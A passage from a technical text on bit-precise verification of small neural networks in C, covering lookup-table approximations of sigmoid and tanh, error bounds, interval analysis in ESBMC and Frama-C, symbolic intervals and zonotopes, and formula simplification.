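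A ReLU only tests a machine word's sign bit and selects one of two values, while a sigmoid in C is `1 / (1 + expf(-u))`. A typical library computes `expf` by reducing the argument to a small range, evaluating a polynomial and scaling the result by a power of two. A bit-precise formula must encode all of these steps, plus an addition and a division, for every neuron.

The polynomial is especially hard for a bit-vector solver because it contains u², which has two unknown factors. A product such as w·x has only one, since the weights are constants. Products of two unknown words are among the hardest operations for such a solver. Writing the library function out in C settles which exponential the checker analyses, but Manino and colleagues saw no visible improvement when they supplied such code.

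It is unclear whether a general method exists for verifying networks with sigmoid or tanh over exact real numbers. Addition, multiplication and comparison are enough to define a ReLU, and an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only these operations. In the 1950s the logician Alfred Tarski asked whether this remains true when the exponential function is added. Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) that verifying networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is equivalent to Tarski's question, which was still open when they wrote.

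A small tolerance removes this obstacle. Isac and colleagues note that computing the range of a network's output is NP-complete if the answer may be off by some ε. *Verisig* (2018) similarly notes that verifying sigmoid networks becomes decidable once every constraint is relaxed by a small δ. A device can represent only finitely many numbers, so verifying its program is decidable even without a tolerance, and the difficulty is the time and memory required. Replacing sigmoid and tanh with lookup tables reduces both but introduces a small error.

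### How many entries a table needs

The size of the table depends on how steep the function is. A function N has the Lipschitz constant λ if its output never changes by more than λ times the change in its input:

```
|N(u1) - N(u2)|  <=  λ * |u1 - u2|
```

For a smooth function, the smallest such λ is the steepest slope. The sigmoid's slope is sigmoid(u)·(1 − sigmoid(u)), which peaks at 0.25 when u = 0. The slope of tanh also peaks at u = 0, where it is 1.

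Suppose the table covers an interval of length L with n evenly spaced samples, including both ends. Neighbouring samples are L/(n − 1) apart. If the program replaces u with one of the two samples on either side of it, u moves by at most that distance, so the output moves by at most λ times as much. Keeping the error within ε therefore requires

```
λ * L / (n - 1)  <=  ε        which gives        n  >=  1 + L * λ / ε
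```

Sena and colleagues apply their table-size theorem to the sigmoid with ε = 0.01. Outside the interval from −20 to 20, the function is practically constant, so one value on each side is enough. Inside, the interval length is L = 40 and the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is λ = 0.25, so the number of samples n must be at least 1 + 40 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 1001, which places them 0.04 apart.

The theorem allows the program to pick either neighbour. If it always picks the nearest sample, u changes by at most half the spacing, and the requirement falls to n ≥ 1 + Lλ/(2ε). For the same sigmoid, 501 samples are then enough. Sena and colleagues instead suggest rounding u to three decimal places in this example, which would need 40,001 samples on the same interval.

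Even 501 samples are more than necessary, because the rule uses the sigmoid's steepest slope everywhere. About half of them lie beyond ±10, where the sigmoid is within 0.00005 of 0 or 1. If the program returns 0 below −4.6 and 1 above 4.6, the error in those regions stays below 0.01, and the interval between them needs only 116 samples.

### The tables in the experiments

For their experiments, Sena and colleagues used the interval from −6 to 6 and compared tables with one, two and three decimal places. Outside the interval, the sigmoid returns 0 or 1 and tanh returns −1 or 1. With two decimal places and rounding to the nearest sample, the sigmoid looks like this:

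```c
float sigmoid_table(float u) {
    if (u <= -6) return 0;
    if (u >= 6)  return 1;
    int i = (int)((u + 6) * 100 + 0.5f);   /* 0 to 1200 */
    return table[i];
}
```

The ends of the interval introduce an error of their own. The true sigmoid of 6 is about 0.9975, so returning 1 is wrong by about 0.0025, however fine the table is. For tanh the corresponding error is only about 0.00001. The Lipschitz rule gives the error inside the interval, and the larger of the two applies to the table as a whole:

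| Decimal places | Entries | Sigmoid, inside the interval | Sigmoid, overall | tanh, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1,201 | 0.00125 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 12,001 | 0.000125 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |

These bounds assume rounding to the nearest sample, and truncation would double the errors inside the interval. Going from two to three decimal places makes the sigmoid table ten times larger without reducing its worst-case error. To benefit from the third decimal, the table would have to extend to about ±9.

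Song and colleagues state that QNNVerifier's ready-made sigmoid and tanh tables keep the error within 0.002. To meet that bound, a sigmoid table must reach at least ±6.22, so one that ends at ±6 is too short, and a tanh table needs samples no more than 0.004 apart. So either the released tables differ from the two-decimal ones described in the 2021 study, or the stated bound is slightly too low.

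Sena and colleagues advise keeping ε well below the step of the number format. The 16-bit format (7, 9), which has the vowel network's minimum integer part, has a step of about 0.00195. The sigmoid's error at the end of the interval is larger than this. At 32 bits, the table is far coarser than the arithmetic around it.

When the word length is short, the approximation is unnecessary because a table can have one entry for each value. The format (6, 2) has only 49 values between −6 and 6, and (7, 1) has 25. Such a table reproduces the activation function exactly, up to the rounding of its output. For the 16-bit format (6, 10), the table has 12,289 entries, about as many as the three-decimal table. At 32 bits it would need hundreds of millions.

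### From one neuron to the next layer

An error in one neuron's output becomes an error in every weighted sum that uses it. If each of the outputs y₁, …, yₘ is off by at most d, the next sum is off by at most

```
(|w1| + |w2| + ... + |wm|) * d
```

because in the worst case every error pushes the sum in the same direction. The next activation function multiplies this shift by at most λ, and its own table adds another ε:

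```
d_next  <=  λ * (|w1| + ... + |wm|) * d  +  ε
```

Suppose the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 20, and the sigmoid tables have an error of up to 0.0025. The first layer's outputs are then off by up to 0.0025, and the sums in the second layer by up to 0.05. Since the sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, the second layer's outputs are off by up to 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.015, and the sums in the third layer by up to 0.3. If these sums are the class scores, the tables can change the prediction when the two highest scores are close together.

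Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, prove the general version of this bound. The error of each network output is at most a weighted sum of the errors of the individual neurons, and the weights can be computed layer by layer. They explain that the bound is usually too pessimistic because it uses the steepest slope in a neuron's whole range, although the neuron may be operating where the function is almost flat, and because it ignores errors that cancel when their weights have opposite signs.

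### One, two or three decimal places

Sena and colleagues measured the effect of the table's resolution on the 81 iris runs and 75 vowel runs of their standard suite. Between one and two decimal places, the verdict changed in a single run out of 156:

| Verdict with one decimal place | Verdict with two | Iris runs | Vowel runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 72 | 21 |
| unsafe | unsafe | 9 | 53 |
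| unsafe | safe | 0 | 1 |

The verdict changed in only one run, where ESBMC found a counterexample for a vowel property with the coarse table and proved the property with the finer one.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the results could hardly have differed in some of the runs. If the 8-bit vowel networks used the format (7, 1), every weighted sum was a multiple of 0.5. Both tables contain these values exactly, so the two programs would have computed the same function in all 25 of those runs.

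The three-decimal table overwhelmed the machine's 128 GB of memory in many runs:

| Verdict with two decimal places | Runs | Same verdict with three | Time-out with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 94 | 90 | 4 |
| unsafe | 62 | 0 | 62 |

All 62 counterexamples were lost. No verdict was reversed, but none of the unsafe properties gave a result, so the experiment cannot show whether any would have turned out to be safe. Running times generally rose with resolution, although some runs became faster. Changing the table changes the neurons' outputs, so the solver may find a counterexample earlier or later in its search.

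The resolution used in the rest of the study's experiments is given as two decimal places in the section on tables, chosen partly because three caused so many time-outs, but as three in the section on limitations. Two is much more likely, since the later experiments produced many counterexamples and the three-decimal runs produced none. According to both sections, the counterexamples were confirmed in a MATLAB version of the networks that did not use the tables, but this checks only the "unsafe" verdicts.

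### When a verdict from a table is sound

If the deployed program uses the same table as the verified one, the table is the network's activation function rather than an approximation of it. A bit-precise check of the C code is then as sound and complete as it would be for a ReLU network. This is realistic on small devices. With 8-bit inputs and outputs, a complete table has 256 entries and takes up 256 bytes.

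If the device computes the sigmoid in another way, the verdict can be wrong in both directions. In a one-decimal table with rounding to the nearest sample, the program returns the entry for 0.9, which is 0.7109, for every sum between 0.85 and 0.95:

| Sum | True sigmoid | Table | Requirement | True verdict | Verdict with the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.7027 | 0.7109 | y ≥ 0.705 | unsafe | safe |
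| 0.94 | 0.7191 | 0.7109 | y ≥ 0.715 | safe | unsafe |

Sena and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce false "safe" and false "unsafe" verdicts, especially when the table's resolution does not match the number format. A false "safe" is the more serious error because it comes with no counterexample, whereas the user can check an "unsafe" verdict by running its counterexample through the real program.

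The repair is to let the output be any value close to the table entry:

```c
float t = sigmoid_table(u);
float y = nondet_float();
__ESBMC_assume(y >= t - EPS && y <= t + EPS);
```

`y` can now take any value within `EPS` of the entry. If the true output always lies in this range, the checker examines every execution of the real program, so a "safe" verdict also holds for the device. `EPS` must therefore cover every source of error, including the spacing of the samples, the ends of the interval, the rounding of the entries and the inaccuracy of the device's own sigmoid. It should also be slightly larger than the calculated value, because the program rounds `t - EPS` and `t + EPS`.

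The drawback is false alarms, because the solver can push one neuron up and its neighbour down in a combination that no real input produces. For example, in a classifier with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, a two-decimal table and absolute weights that add up to 20 for each output, each score can shift by up to 0.1, so the gap between two scores can shrink by up to 0.2. The checker may then fail to prove a property that the real network satisfies by less than 0.2.

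A tighter version uses the fact that sigmoid and tanh never decrease. If u lies between two neighbouring samples, the output lies between their table entries. Where the function is flat, this range is far narrower than a fixed EPS. Schwartz and colleagues recount that Pulina and Tacchella used interval-valued tables of this kind in an early verification method and narrowed the intervals whenever a proof failed.

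Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, also replace activation functions with lookup tables, but for hardware that searches over binary variables. The gap between their lower and upper bounds shrinks in proportion to the spacing of the samples, so a fine enough table is sufficient to prove any property that holds with some margin. Their encoding reduces the number of binary variables per neuron from one per segment to the logarithm of the number of segments, so 1,000 segments need 10 variables instead of 1,000.

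A verifier can also use false alarms to decide which bounds to tighten, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes for S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid. The verifier first tries to prove the property with loose bounds. If it finds a counterexample that the exact network does not reproduce, it tightens only the bounds that allowed that counterexample and tries again.

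### Lines and polynomials instead of steps

Most current verifiers for real-valued networks bound the activation function with two straight lines instead of steps. They compute a range for the neuron's weighted sum, then choose one line that stays below the function on that range and another that stays above it. *Closing the Loop* describes the result as "sound but inexact at nonlinearities" (2026), while the weighted sums remain exact.

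Approximating a smooth function takes far fewer straight segments than steps. Halving the width of each piece halves the error for steps and divides it by about four for straight segments. For the sigmoid between −20 and 20 with ε = 0.01, 44 equal segments are enough, whereas a lookup table needs 501 entries. A C harness can also implement the segments, using a chain of if-then-else statements with one multiplication by a constant in each branch.

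The bounds become loose when a neuron's range is wide. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, deal with this by splitting the range in two and computing new lines for each half. Their method is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the VNN-COMP competitions of 2023 and 2024. They tested it on networks that classify small colour photographs, using 100 difficult robustness properties per network and a limit of 300 seconds:

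| Network | Proved without splitting | Proved with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 6 layers of 200 neurons | 39 | 50 |
| tanh, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 25 | 49 |
| tanh, 6 layers of 100 neurons | 6 | 10 |

These networks are far larger than the iris and vowel networks, but the proofs concern exact arithmetic. Shi and colleagues also removed the properties a simpler method could prove and those an attack could break, so the numbers are not general success rates.

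Schwartz and colleagues choose the segments in advance. For each neuron, one algorithm finds the best breakpoints for every possible number of segments. A second algorithm then divides a fixed total number of segments among the neurons, giving more to those whose errors affect the output most. Each neuron also has a "bounded, nondeterministic error term", the same technique as the EPS range above. On test networks with 20 to 22,000 parameters, this allocation gave consistently narrower output bounds than using the same number of segments for every neuron. However, the implementation measures each error at 1,000 grid points. The team judged the correction for the gaps between these points negligible and left it out, so the bounds are not strictly guaranteed.

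Polynomials can follow the curve more closely still. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compare Taylor polynomials, which match a function at one point, with Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate it across a whole interval. For the standard sigmoid, the Taylor series around 0 converges only within a distance of π, so on a wider range such as −6 to 6, adding terms eventually increases the error. Chebyshev approximations converge on an interval of any width, and the degree they need grows only in proportion to that width. Both methods come with a guaranteed error bound, so a "proven" result is sound, but "unknown" may mean either that the system is unsafe or that the bounds are too loose.

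None of these bounds alone accounts for the device's rounding. They apply to a fixed-point program only if the error term includes the rounding of the weighted sums and of the activation function.

Another approach is to bound the difference between two networks directly. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) does this for networks whose activation functions have been replaced with polynomials to run on encrypted data. It tracks the difference from the original network layer by layer, which gives tighter bounds than analysing the two networks separately. The same reasoning would apply to a lookup table. If the table changes each score by at most 0.1, and the checker proves that the right class always scores more than 0.2 above the others in the network with the table, then the original network also always picks the right class.

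## Bounding every neuron with interval analysis

A safety property restricts only a network's inputs, but this also limits the value of every neuron. If no pixel may change by more than a few shades of grey, the weighted sums in the first layer can change only by a limited amount, and so can every value computed from them. A bit-vector solver could derive these limits from the formula by itself, but it would have to do so bit by bit, often repeating the work in different parts of the search. Interval analysis computes them beforehand, in one pass through the network, and writes them into the program.

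Interval analysis computes an interval invariant for each variable, which is a lower and an upper bound on its value that hold in every examined execution. Ramon Moore introduced the technique in the 1960s to bound rounding errors in scientific computing, according to *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* (Menezes, Manino et al., 2024).

### Passing intervals through a neuron

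Suppose each input xᵢ of a neuron lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The weighted sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every input with a negative weight is at its upper bound. The largest sum needs the opposite choice:

```
lower = b + (sum of w_i*l_i over positive w_i) + (sum of w_i*u_i over negative w_i)
upper = b + (sum of w_i*u_i over positive w_i) + (sum of w_i*l_i over negative w_i)
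```

If the inputs can vary independently, both bounds are exact in real arithmetic, because some permitted input reaches each of them.

ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so the output interval of such an activation function N is [N(lower), N(upper)]. If the lower bound of a ReLU's input is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing and the program can omit it. If the upper bound is at most 0, the output is always 0. If the interval includes both positive and negative numbers, the ReLU stays undecided and the solver has to consider both branches. Ten undecided ReLUs produce up to 1,024 combinations of branches.

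When the activation function is a lookup table, the interval limits which entries the program can reach. A sum between 2.5 and 3.0 can reach only 51 of the 1,201 entries in a two-decimal sigmoid table, so the output lies between about 0.924 and 0.953.

### The two-neuron network on a box of inputs

The network from the first section, f = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), shows what this achieves and where it falls short. Let x₁ lie in [0.7, 0.8] and x₂ in [0.45, 0.55]. In exact arithmetic:

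| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| First sum, 2x₁ − 3x₂ | 1.4 − 1.65 = −0.25 | 1.6 − 1.35 = 0.25 |
| First neuron after ReLU | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second sum, x₁ + 4x₂ | 0.7 + 1.8 = 2.5 | 0.8 + 2.2 = 3.0 |
| Second neuron after ReLU | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Output f | 2.5 | 3.25 |

The first ReLU stays undecided. The second sum is always positive, so its ReLU can go.

The true range of f is narrower. With the second ReLU gone, f is the larger of x₁ + 4x₂, its value when the first neuron is off, and 3x₁ + x₂, its value when the neuron is on. Both expressions increase with x₁ and x₂, so f ranges from 2.55 at (0.7, 0.45) to 3.0 at (0.8, 0.55).

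The intervals miss this because they don't record that both neurons depend on the same inputs. The second sum is 2.5 only at (0.7, 0.45), where the first neuron gives 0.05, not 0. The neurons also can't reach their upper bounds together, because the first reaches 0.25 only if x₂ = 0.45 and the second reaches 3.0 only if x₂ = 0.55.

The interval bound of 2.5 is too low to prove the requirement f ≥ 2.52, but a solver can prove it because its formula still contains the inputs. If the first neuron is on, f = 3x₁ + x₂, which is at least 2.1 + 0.45 = 2.55. If it is off, then 3x₂ ≥ 2x₁, so x₂ is at least 0.466…, and f = x₁ + 4x₂ is at least 2.566….

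The same happens on a device with six fractional bits that rounds its inputs to the nearest value. The requirement becomes f ≥ 162/64 on this device. Interval analysis guarantees only f ≥ 161/64, although the true minimum is 164/64.

The loss grows with depth, because each layer magnifies the width of an interval just as it magnifies the error of a lookup table. Suppose the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 20 in a sigmoid network, and the input intervals are 0.01 wide. The intervals for the sums can then be 0.2 wide in the first layer, 1 in the second and 5 in the third, even if the actual values vary far less. Sigmoid outputs stay between 0 and 1, which limits the width. Once the width reaches that limit, the analysis gives no more information than the crude range the designer already computed to choose the number of integer bits.

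### Writing the bounds into the program

Each interval becomes an assume statement directly after the assignment it describes. For a floating-point version of the example, the code looks like this:

```c
__ESBMC_assume(x1 >= 0.7f && x1 <= 0.8f);
__ESBMC_assume(x2 >= 0.45f && x2 <= 0.55f);

float a = 2*x1 - 3*x2;
__ESBMC_assume(a >= -0.2501f && a <= 0.2501f);
if (a < 0) a = 0;

float b = x1 + 4*x2;
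__ESBMC_assume(b >= 2.4999f && b <= 3.0001f);
                                /* ReLU omitted: b is positive */
float f = a + b;
assert(f >= 2.52f);
```

The bounds are slightly wider than in the table because floating-point results can fall just outside the exact range. For the same reason, an interval analyser for floating-point code has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

A correct bound does not exclude any execution, so it cannot change the verdict. It only lets the solver reject impossible partial assignments earlier. On the ten-bit device that rounds to nearest, the second sum lies between 161/64 and 191/64, which are stored as 0010100001 and 0010111111. Every number in this range starts with 00101, so the first five of the variable's ten bits are constant. An encoding can also use such bounds to give the variable fewer bits.

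QNNVerifier gets its bounds from EVA, the "evolved value analysis" plug-in of Frama-C. In an example from Song and colleagues, calls such as `Frama_C_float_interval(100, 1200)` set the input ranges. According to the Frama-C manual, the plug-in is context-sensitive, meaning it distinguishes between calls of the same function. In network code, one function often computes every neuron, so an analysis that merged all the calls would give every neuron the same wide interval.

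### Frama-C and ESBMC in the 2021 experiments

Sena and colleagues tested two sources of intervals on their standard iris and vowel runs. When the property held, bounds from Frama-C cut verification time by up to two orders of magnitude compared with running ESBMC without interval analysis. They did not speed up runs that ended in a counterexample. ESBMC's own `-interval-analysis` option had almost no effect on either kind of run.

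The bounds probably help more with safe properties because the solver must rule out every permitted input to prove one, and the bounds shorten that work. An unsafe property can be refuted with a single input, which the solver seems to find quickly on these small networks even without the bounds.

According to the study, ESBMC's option did so little because it handled only integer variables at the time, whereas Frama-C also handles floating-point ones. Fixed-point values are integers in C, but the harness starts from `float` inputs, so the integer analysis probably had no finite input ranges to pass on to the neurons.

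Sena and colleagues used both Frama-C's intervals and ESBMC's interval option in their later experiments, and they report this as the best combination. However, the plots for this part of the study compare each source only with no intervals. ESBMC's option added so little that most of the benefit must come from Frama-C.

The plots also compare run times. A speed-up that appears only for "safe" verdicts should be checked, because a bound that is too tight can also make a run faster by excluding a violation from the search. Comparing the verdicts with and without bounds, wherever both runs finish, would distinguish this error from a legitimate speed-up.

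### Intervals in later versions of ESBMC

ESBMC's developers have since rebuilt the analysis. *ESBMC v7.4* (Menezes, Aldughaim and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that keeps a minimum and a maximum for each variable at each statement. ESBMC uses these intervals to replace any variable that can have only one value with that constant. It also simplifies conditions that are always true or always false, which would remove the second ReLU in the example. Finally, it uses the intervals to add assumptions to the code, restricted to the variables in the statement concerned.

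For the software verification competition, however, the team turned off interval arithmetic, so the result of any arithmetic operation received infinite bounds. This loses little information about variables' bounds in a program that mostly compares flags with constants, but nearly all of it in a neural network, because a neuron's sum is an arithmetic result.

Loops were the reason. Consider the loop that adds up a neuron's inputs:

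```c
for (int i = 0; i < m; i++)
    sum = fxp_add(sum, fxp_mult(w[i], x[i]));
```

An interval analysis has to find bounds for `sum` that hold on every pass through the loop. It does not track the relation between `sum` and `i`, so the interval grows on each pass and keeps growing past m passes. Widening replaces any bound that keeps moving with infinity, so the analysis ends quickly but gives no useful bound. Network code therefore needs its loops unrolled before the interval analysis, not only before the solver runs.

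The 2024 study measured the new analysis on 9,537 C programs from the competition, with limits of 120 seconds and 6 GB per program:

| | Without intervals | With intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Safe programs proved | 2,611 | 2,789 |
| Violations found | 1,657 | 1,654 |
| Time-outs | 5,112 | 4,848 |
| Out of memory | 119 | 208 |

As in 2021, intervals helped with proofs but not with finding violations. The gain is much smaller than the speed-up from Frama-C, but the programs are very different. Menezes and colleagues attribute most of the extra results to software that reacts to events, where intervals rule out many paths, and to programs with infinite loops, whereas a feed-forward network neither reacts to events nor loops forever.

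In the same study, on the categories where intervals had made a difference, ESBMC proved 1,991 programs safe without interval arithmetic, 1,640 with it, and 1,992 with both interval arithmetic and widening. Interval arithmetic therefore had little benefit for general software. Adding interval assumptions only around loops gave 1,989 proofs, while restating the bounds of all variables at every instruction gave 1,925 and reduced the number of violations found from 997 to 926. A network harness should therefore bound each neuron's sum once, where the program computes it, and not repeat old bounds on every line.

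Current versions cover floating-point variables as well as integers, according to ESBMC's *Interval Analysis*, a page of the tool's documentation. Tracking ranges through arithmetic still needs a separate option, and a further option prints the intervals:

```
esbmc network.c --floatbv --interval-analysis \
      --interval-analysis-arithmetic --interval-analysis-dump
```

The printout shows whether the neurons have finite bounds. They may not if the code uses pointers, because in the 2024 implementation every write through a pointer erased all known bounds. This would affect code from keras2c, which stores its arrays behind pointers. The documentation gives no measurements on neural networks, so it is unclear whether the built-in analysis can now replace Frama-C for this purpose.

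ESBMC can also use intervals to avoid calling the solver. According to its feature list, the option `--interval-symex-assert` makes it accept assertions that the intervals already prove. In the example, f ≥ 2.4 would qualify because the lower bound of f is 2.5.

Another option, `--goto-contractor`, works backwards from the assertion. A contractor shrinks a box of values without losing any solution of a given condition. If f ≥ 2.52 failed in the two-neuron network, x₁ + 4x₂ would have to be below 2.52, because the first neuron never contributes less than 0. Since x₂ is at least 0.45 and x₁ at least 0.7, this leaves only x₁ < 0.72 and x₂ < 0.455. In this smaller box the first sum is greater than 1.4 − 1.365 = 0.035, so f is greater than 2.535, which contradicts the assumption that f < 2.52. Combining backward and forward steps thus proves a property that the forward intervals alone could not,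 without examining the two branches of the ReLU separately.

### When a bound is wrong

According to ESBMC's documentation, the assumptions from its interval analysis cannot remove real behaviour. This holds as long as the analysis is correct and describes the same arithmetic as the program under test. When the bounds come from another tool or an earlier version of the code, nobody has checked that the arithmetic matches.

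QNNVerifier's order of steps, in which Frama-C runs before the tool introduces fixed-point arithmetic, invites this mistake. The two-neuron network shows the consequences for a whole region. On a device that truncates its inputs to sixty-fourths, x₁ runs from 44 to 51 and x₂ from 28 to 35, which makes 64 possible inputs. The bounds no longer fit:

| Quantity, in sixty-fourths | Bounds from exact arithmetic | Range on the truncating device |
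|---|---|---|
| First sum | −16 to 16 | −17 to 18 |
| Second sum | 160 to 192 | 156 to 191 |

If the requirement is f ≥ 2.51, which means at least 161 sixty-fourths, the device violates it for exactly one input, x₁ = 44 and x₂ = 28, where the second sum is 156 and f is 160. But the statement `assume(b >= 160)` discards this input, so the checker reports the program safe.

The usual test for contradictory assumptions, checking that `assert(0)` fails, does not detect the two wrong bounds. Together they discard only six of the 64 inputs, so `assert(0)` still fails for the other 58.

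The remedy is to prove the bounds before relying on them. A macro lets the same file serve for both runs:

```c
#ifdef CHECK_BOUNDS
#define BOUND(c) assert(c)
#else
#define BOUND(c) __ESBMC_assume(c)
#endif

b = x1 + 4*x2;
BOUND(b >= 160 && b <= 192);
```

With `CHECK_BOUNDS` defined, the checker returns x₁ = 44, x₂ = 28 and b = 156, or another input that breaks the bound. Once the programmer has corrected the interval and the first run succeeds, the second run can safely assume the corrected interval. Both runs must make the same assumptions about the inputs.

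For a deep network, proving all bounds at once may be nearly as hard as proving the original property. It is easier to write an assert followed by an assume with the same condition:

```c
assert(b >= 156 && b <= 191);
__ESBMC_assume(b >= 156 && b <= 191);
```

The checker evaluates the statements in order, so an execution that violates the bound fails the assertion before the assumption can discard it. If the bound holds, the assumption excludes no executions, and the solver can use it to establish the bounds in the next layer. Each new bound then depends only on the previous layer's intervals.

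Checking bounds costs solver time, so it helps if they are right from the start. One way is to run the interval calculation in the device's own arithmetic, with the functions from the fixed-point program:

```c
fxp_t lower_bound(const fxp_t *w, const fxp_t *lo,
                  const fxp_t *hi, int m, fxp_t b) {
    fxp_t s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < m; i++)
        s = fxp_add(s, fxp_mult(w[i], w[i] >= 0 ? lo[i] : hi[i]));
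    return fxp_add(s, b);
}
```

This works because truncation never reverses the order of two numbers. If one input is no larger than another, its truncated product with a positive weight is no larger either. For the second neuron, the function returns 44 + 4·28 = 156, the correct bound. The function for the upper bound swaps `lo` and `hi`. The method fails if a sum wraps around, so both the lower and upper sums must stay within the format's range at every step.

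An ordinary interval analyser loses the bounds on every sum in the fixed-point code that can have either sign. This happens because the function `wrap` keeps the lowest ten bits with a mask. If a sum lies between −17 and 18, the mask turns −17 to −1 into 1007 to 1023 and leaves 0 to 18 unchanged. The smallest interval containing both groups is 0 to 1023, which the rest of the function turns into −512 to 511, the format's entire range. If the programmer has first proved that no value overflows, `wrap` has no effect, and the analyser can work on a version of the code without it.

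A third option is to widen the bounds from exact arithmetic by the largest possible rounding error. Truncation lowers each input by less than one step, so the analysis can extend each input interval down by one step. Each truncated product also loses less than one step, so the lower bound for a neuron with m inputs must drop by another m steps. The analysis should use the rounded weights that the device stores.

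Mismatches can arise even when the code is unchanged. With the option `-fixedbv`, ESBMC treats a C `float` as a fixed-point number, while Frama-C does not, so bounds that only just hold in one arithmetic may fail in the other. Bounds computed for one input box also hold for any smaller box inside it, but may not hold for a larger one. Bounds from a contractor hold only for executions that violate one assertion, so they cannot be relied on when checking other properties.

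The analysers can contain errors too. Menezes and colleagues warn that function pointers may lead ESBMC to incorrect invariants, and network code can contain such pointers, for instance to select a layer's activation function. Their paper also lists a rule for multiplying intervals that combines the wrong end points, probably because of a misprint. For [−1, 1] times [0, 2], the rule gives [−2, 0], which excludes 1 × 2 = 2. An analyser that uses this rule can produce bounds that hide violations.

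### Symbolic intervals and zonotopes

Tighter methods keep some of the information about how neurons depend on the inputs, which plain intervals discard. Symbolic interval analysis bounds a neuron with two linear expressions in the inputs instead of two numbers, and substitutes the numerical ranges of the inputs only at the end.

In the example, the second neuron is exactly x₁ + 4x₂. The first is undecided, so the method encloses its ReLU between two straight lines. For a sum a between −0.25 and 0.25, the line from (−0.25, 0) to (0.25, 0.25) lies above the ReLU, and the line through the origin with slope 1 lies below it:

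```
a  <=  ReLU(a)  <=  0.5*a + 0.125
```

Inserting a = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and adding the second neuron gives

```
3*x1 + x2  <=  f  <=  2*x1 + 2.5*x2 + 0.125
```

Therefore, f lies between 2.55 and 3.1 on the box. The lower bound is exact because terms with opposite signs cancelled before the method substituted any numbers. The lower line ReLU(a) ≥ 0 is just as valid but would give a lower bound of only 2.5 again.

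A zonotope instead describes each neuron with one linear expression plus error variables that range from −1 to 1. Every undecided ReLU adds one such variable, which later neurons share, so errors can cancel as well. Here ReLU(a) = 0.5a + 0.0625 + 0.0625e, with e between −1 and 1:

| Method | Lower bound for f | Upper bound for f | Proves f ≥ 2.52? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.5 | 3.25 | no |
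| Zonotope | 2.525 | 3.1 | yes |
| Symbolic interval | 2.55 | 3.1 | yes |
| Exact range | 2.55 | 3.0 | yes |

Sena and colleagues chose plain intervals because they are simple, and consider it an open question whether tighter domains would reduce the search enough to justify the extra computation.

Computing the bounds is unlikely to be the obstacle for small networks. The vowel network has 19 neurons and 25 inputs, so plain intervals need 38 numbers and symbolic ones need about a thousand. Zonotopes grow faster, because a neuron in the last layer of a network with 1,000 undecided ReLUs can have more than 1,000 terms.

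The extra work for the solver is harder to predict. An assumption such as f ≥ 3x₁ + x₂ preserves the connection between variables, but it adds multiplications and additions for the solver to process. A compromise that requires less solver work is to use the tighter method only for preprocessing and write only its final numbers into the code. In the example, the program would then contain f ≥ 2.55 and f ≤ 3.1, which take no more space than the looser interval bounds.

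The linear bounds need the same checks as any others. Manino and colleagues point out that floating-point and real arithmetic differ enough to invalidate many proofs by real-valued verifiers, and these bounds come from the same kind of calculation. On the truncating device, f can fall to 160/64, or 2.5, so assuming f ≥ 2.55 would discard real executions. Tighter bounds leave less room for rounding, so the methods that produce them need an explicit error term or a preliminary assert even more than plain intervals do.

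## Shrinking the formula: simplification, slicing and reordered sums

Interval bounds narrow the values a solver must consider, but they leave most of the program's operations in the formula. ESBMC tries to remove or rearrange some of these operations before it calls the solver. According to *Finding Software Vulnerabilities in Open-Source C Projects via Bounded Model Checking* (2023), the tool first converts the program to single-assignment form, then propagates constants and slices away unneeded instructions, and finally translates the rest into SMT.

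### Three neurons, before and after

Sena and colleagues illustrate the steps on a program small enough to check by hand. Its inputs x and y are Boolean, so each is 0 or 1:

```c
a = 2*x - 3*y;    a = a < 0 ? 0 : a;
b = x + 4*y;      b = b < 0 ? 0 : b;
f = 3*x + y;      f = f < 0 ? 0 : f;
assert(a <= 2 && b <= 5 && f <= 4);
```

In single-assignment form, with the assertion negated, the program becomes:

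```
a1 = 2*x1 - 3*y1
a2 = (if a1 < 0 then 0 else a1)
b1 = x1 + 4*y1
b2 = (if b1 < 0 then 0 else b1)
f1 = 3*x1 + y1
f2 = (if f1 < 0 then 0 else f1)
not (a2 <= 2 and b2 <= 5 and f2 <= 4)
```

There are only four possible inputs:

| x | y | a1 | b1 | f1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 4 |

The sums b1 and f1 are never negative, so the conditions (or guards) of their ReLUs are always false. The checker can establish this from interval bounds or by asking the solver about each guard. It then applies rules such as these, where p and q stand for any expressions and g for any condition:

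```
if true then p else q    =  p         p and true   =  p
if false then p else q   =  q         p and false  =  false
if g then p else p       =  p         p or true    =  true
```

Two of the three ReLUs disappear:

```
a1 = 2*x1 - 3*y1
a2 = (if a1 < 0 then 0 else a1)
b1 = x1 + 4*y1
f1 = 3*x1 + y1
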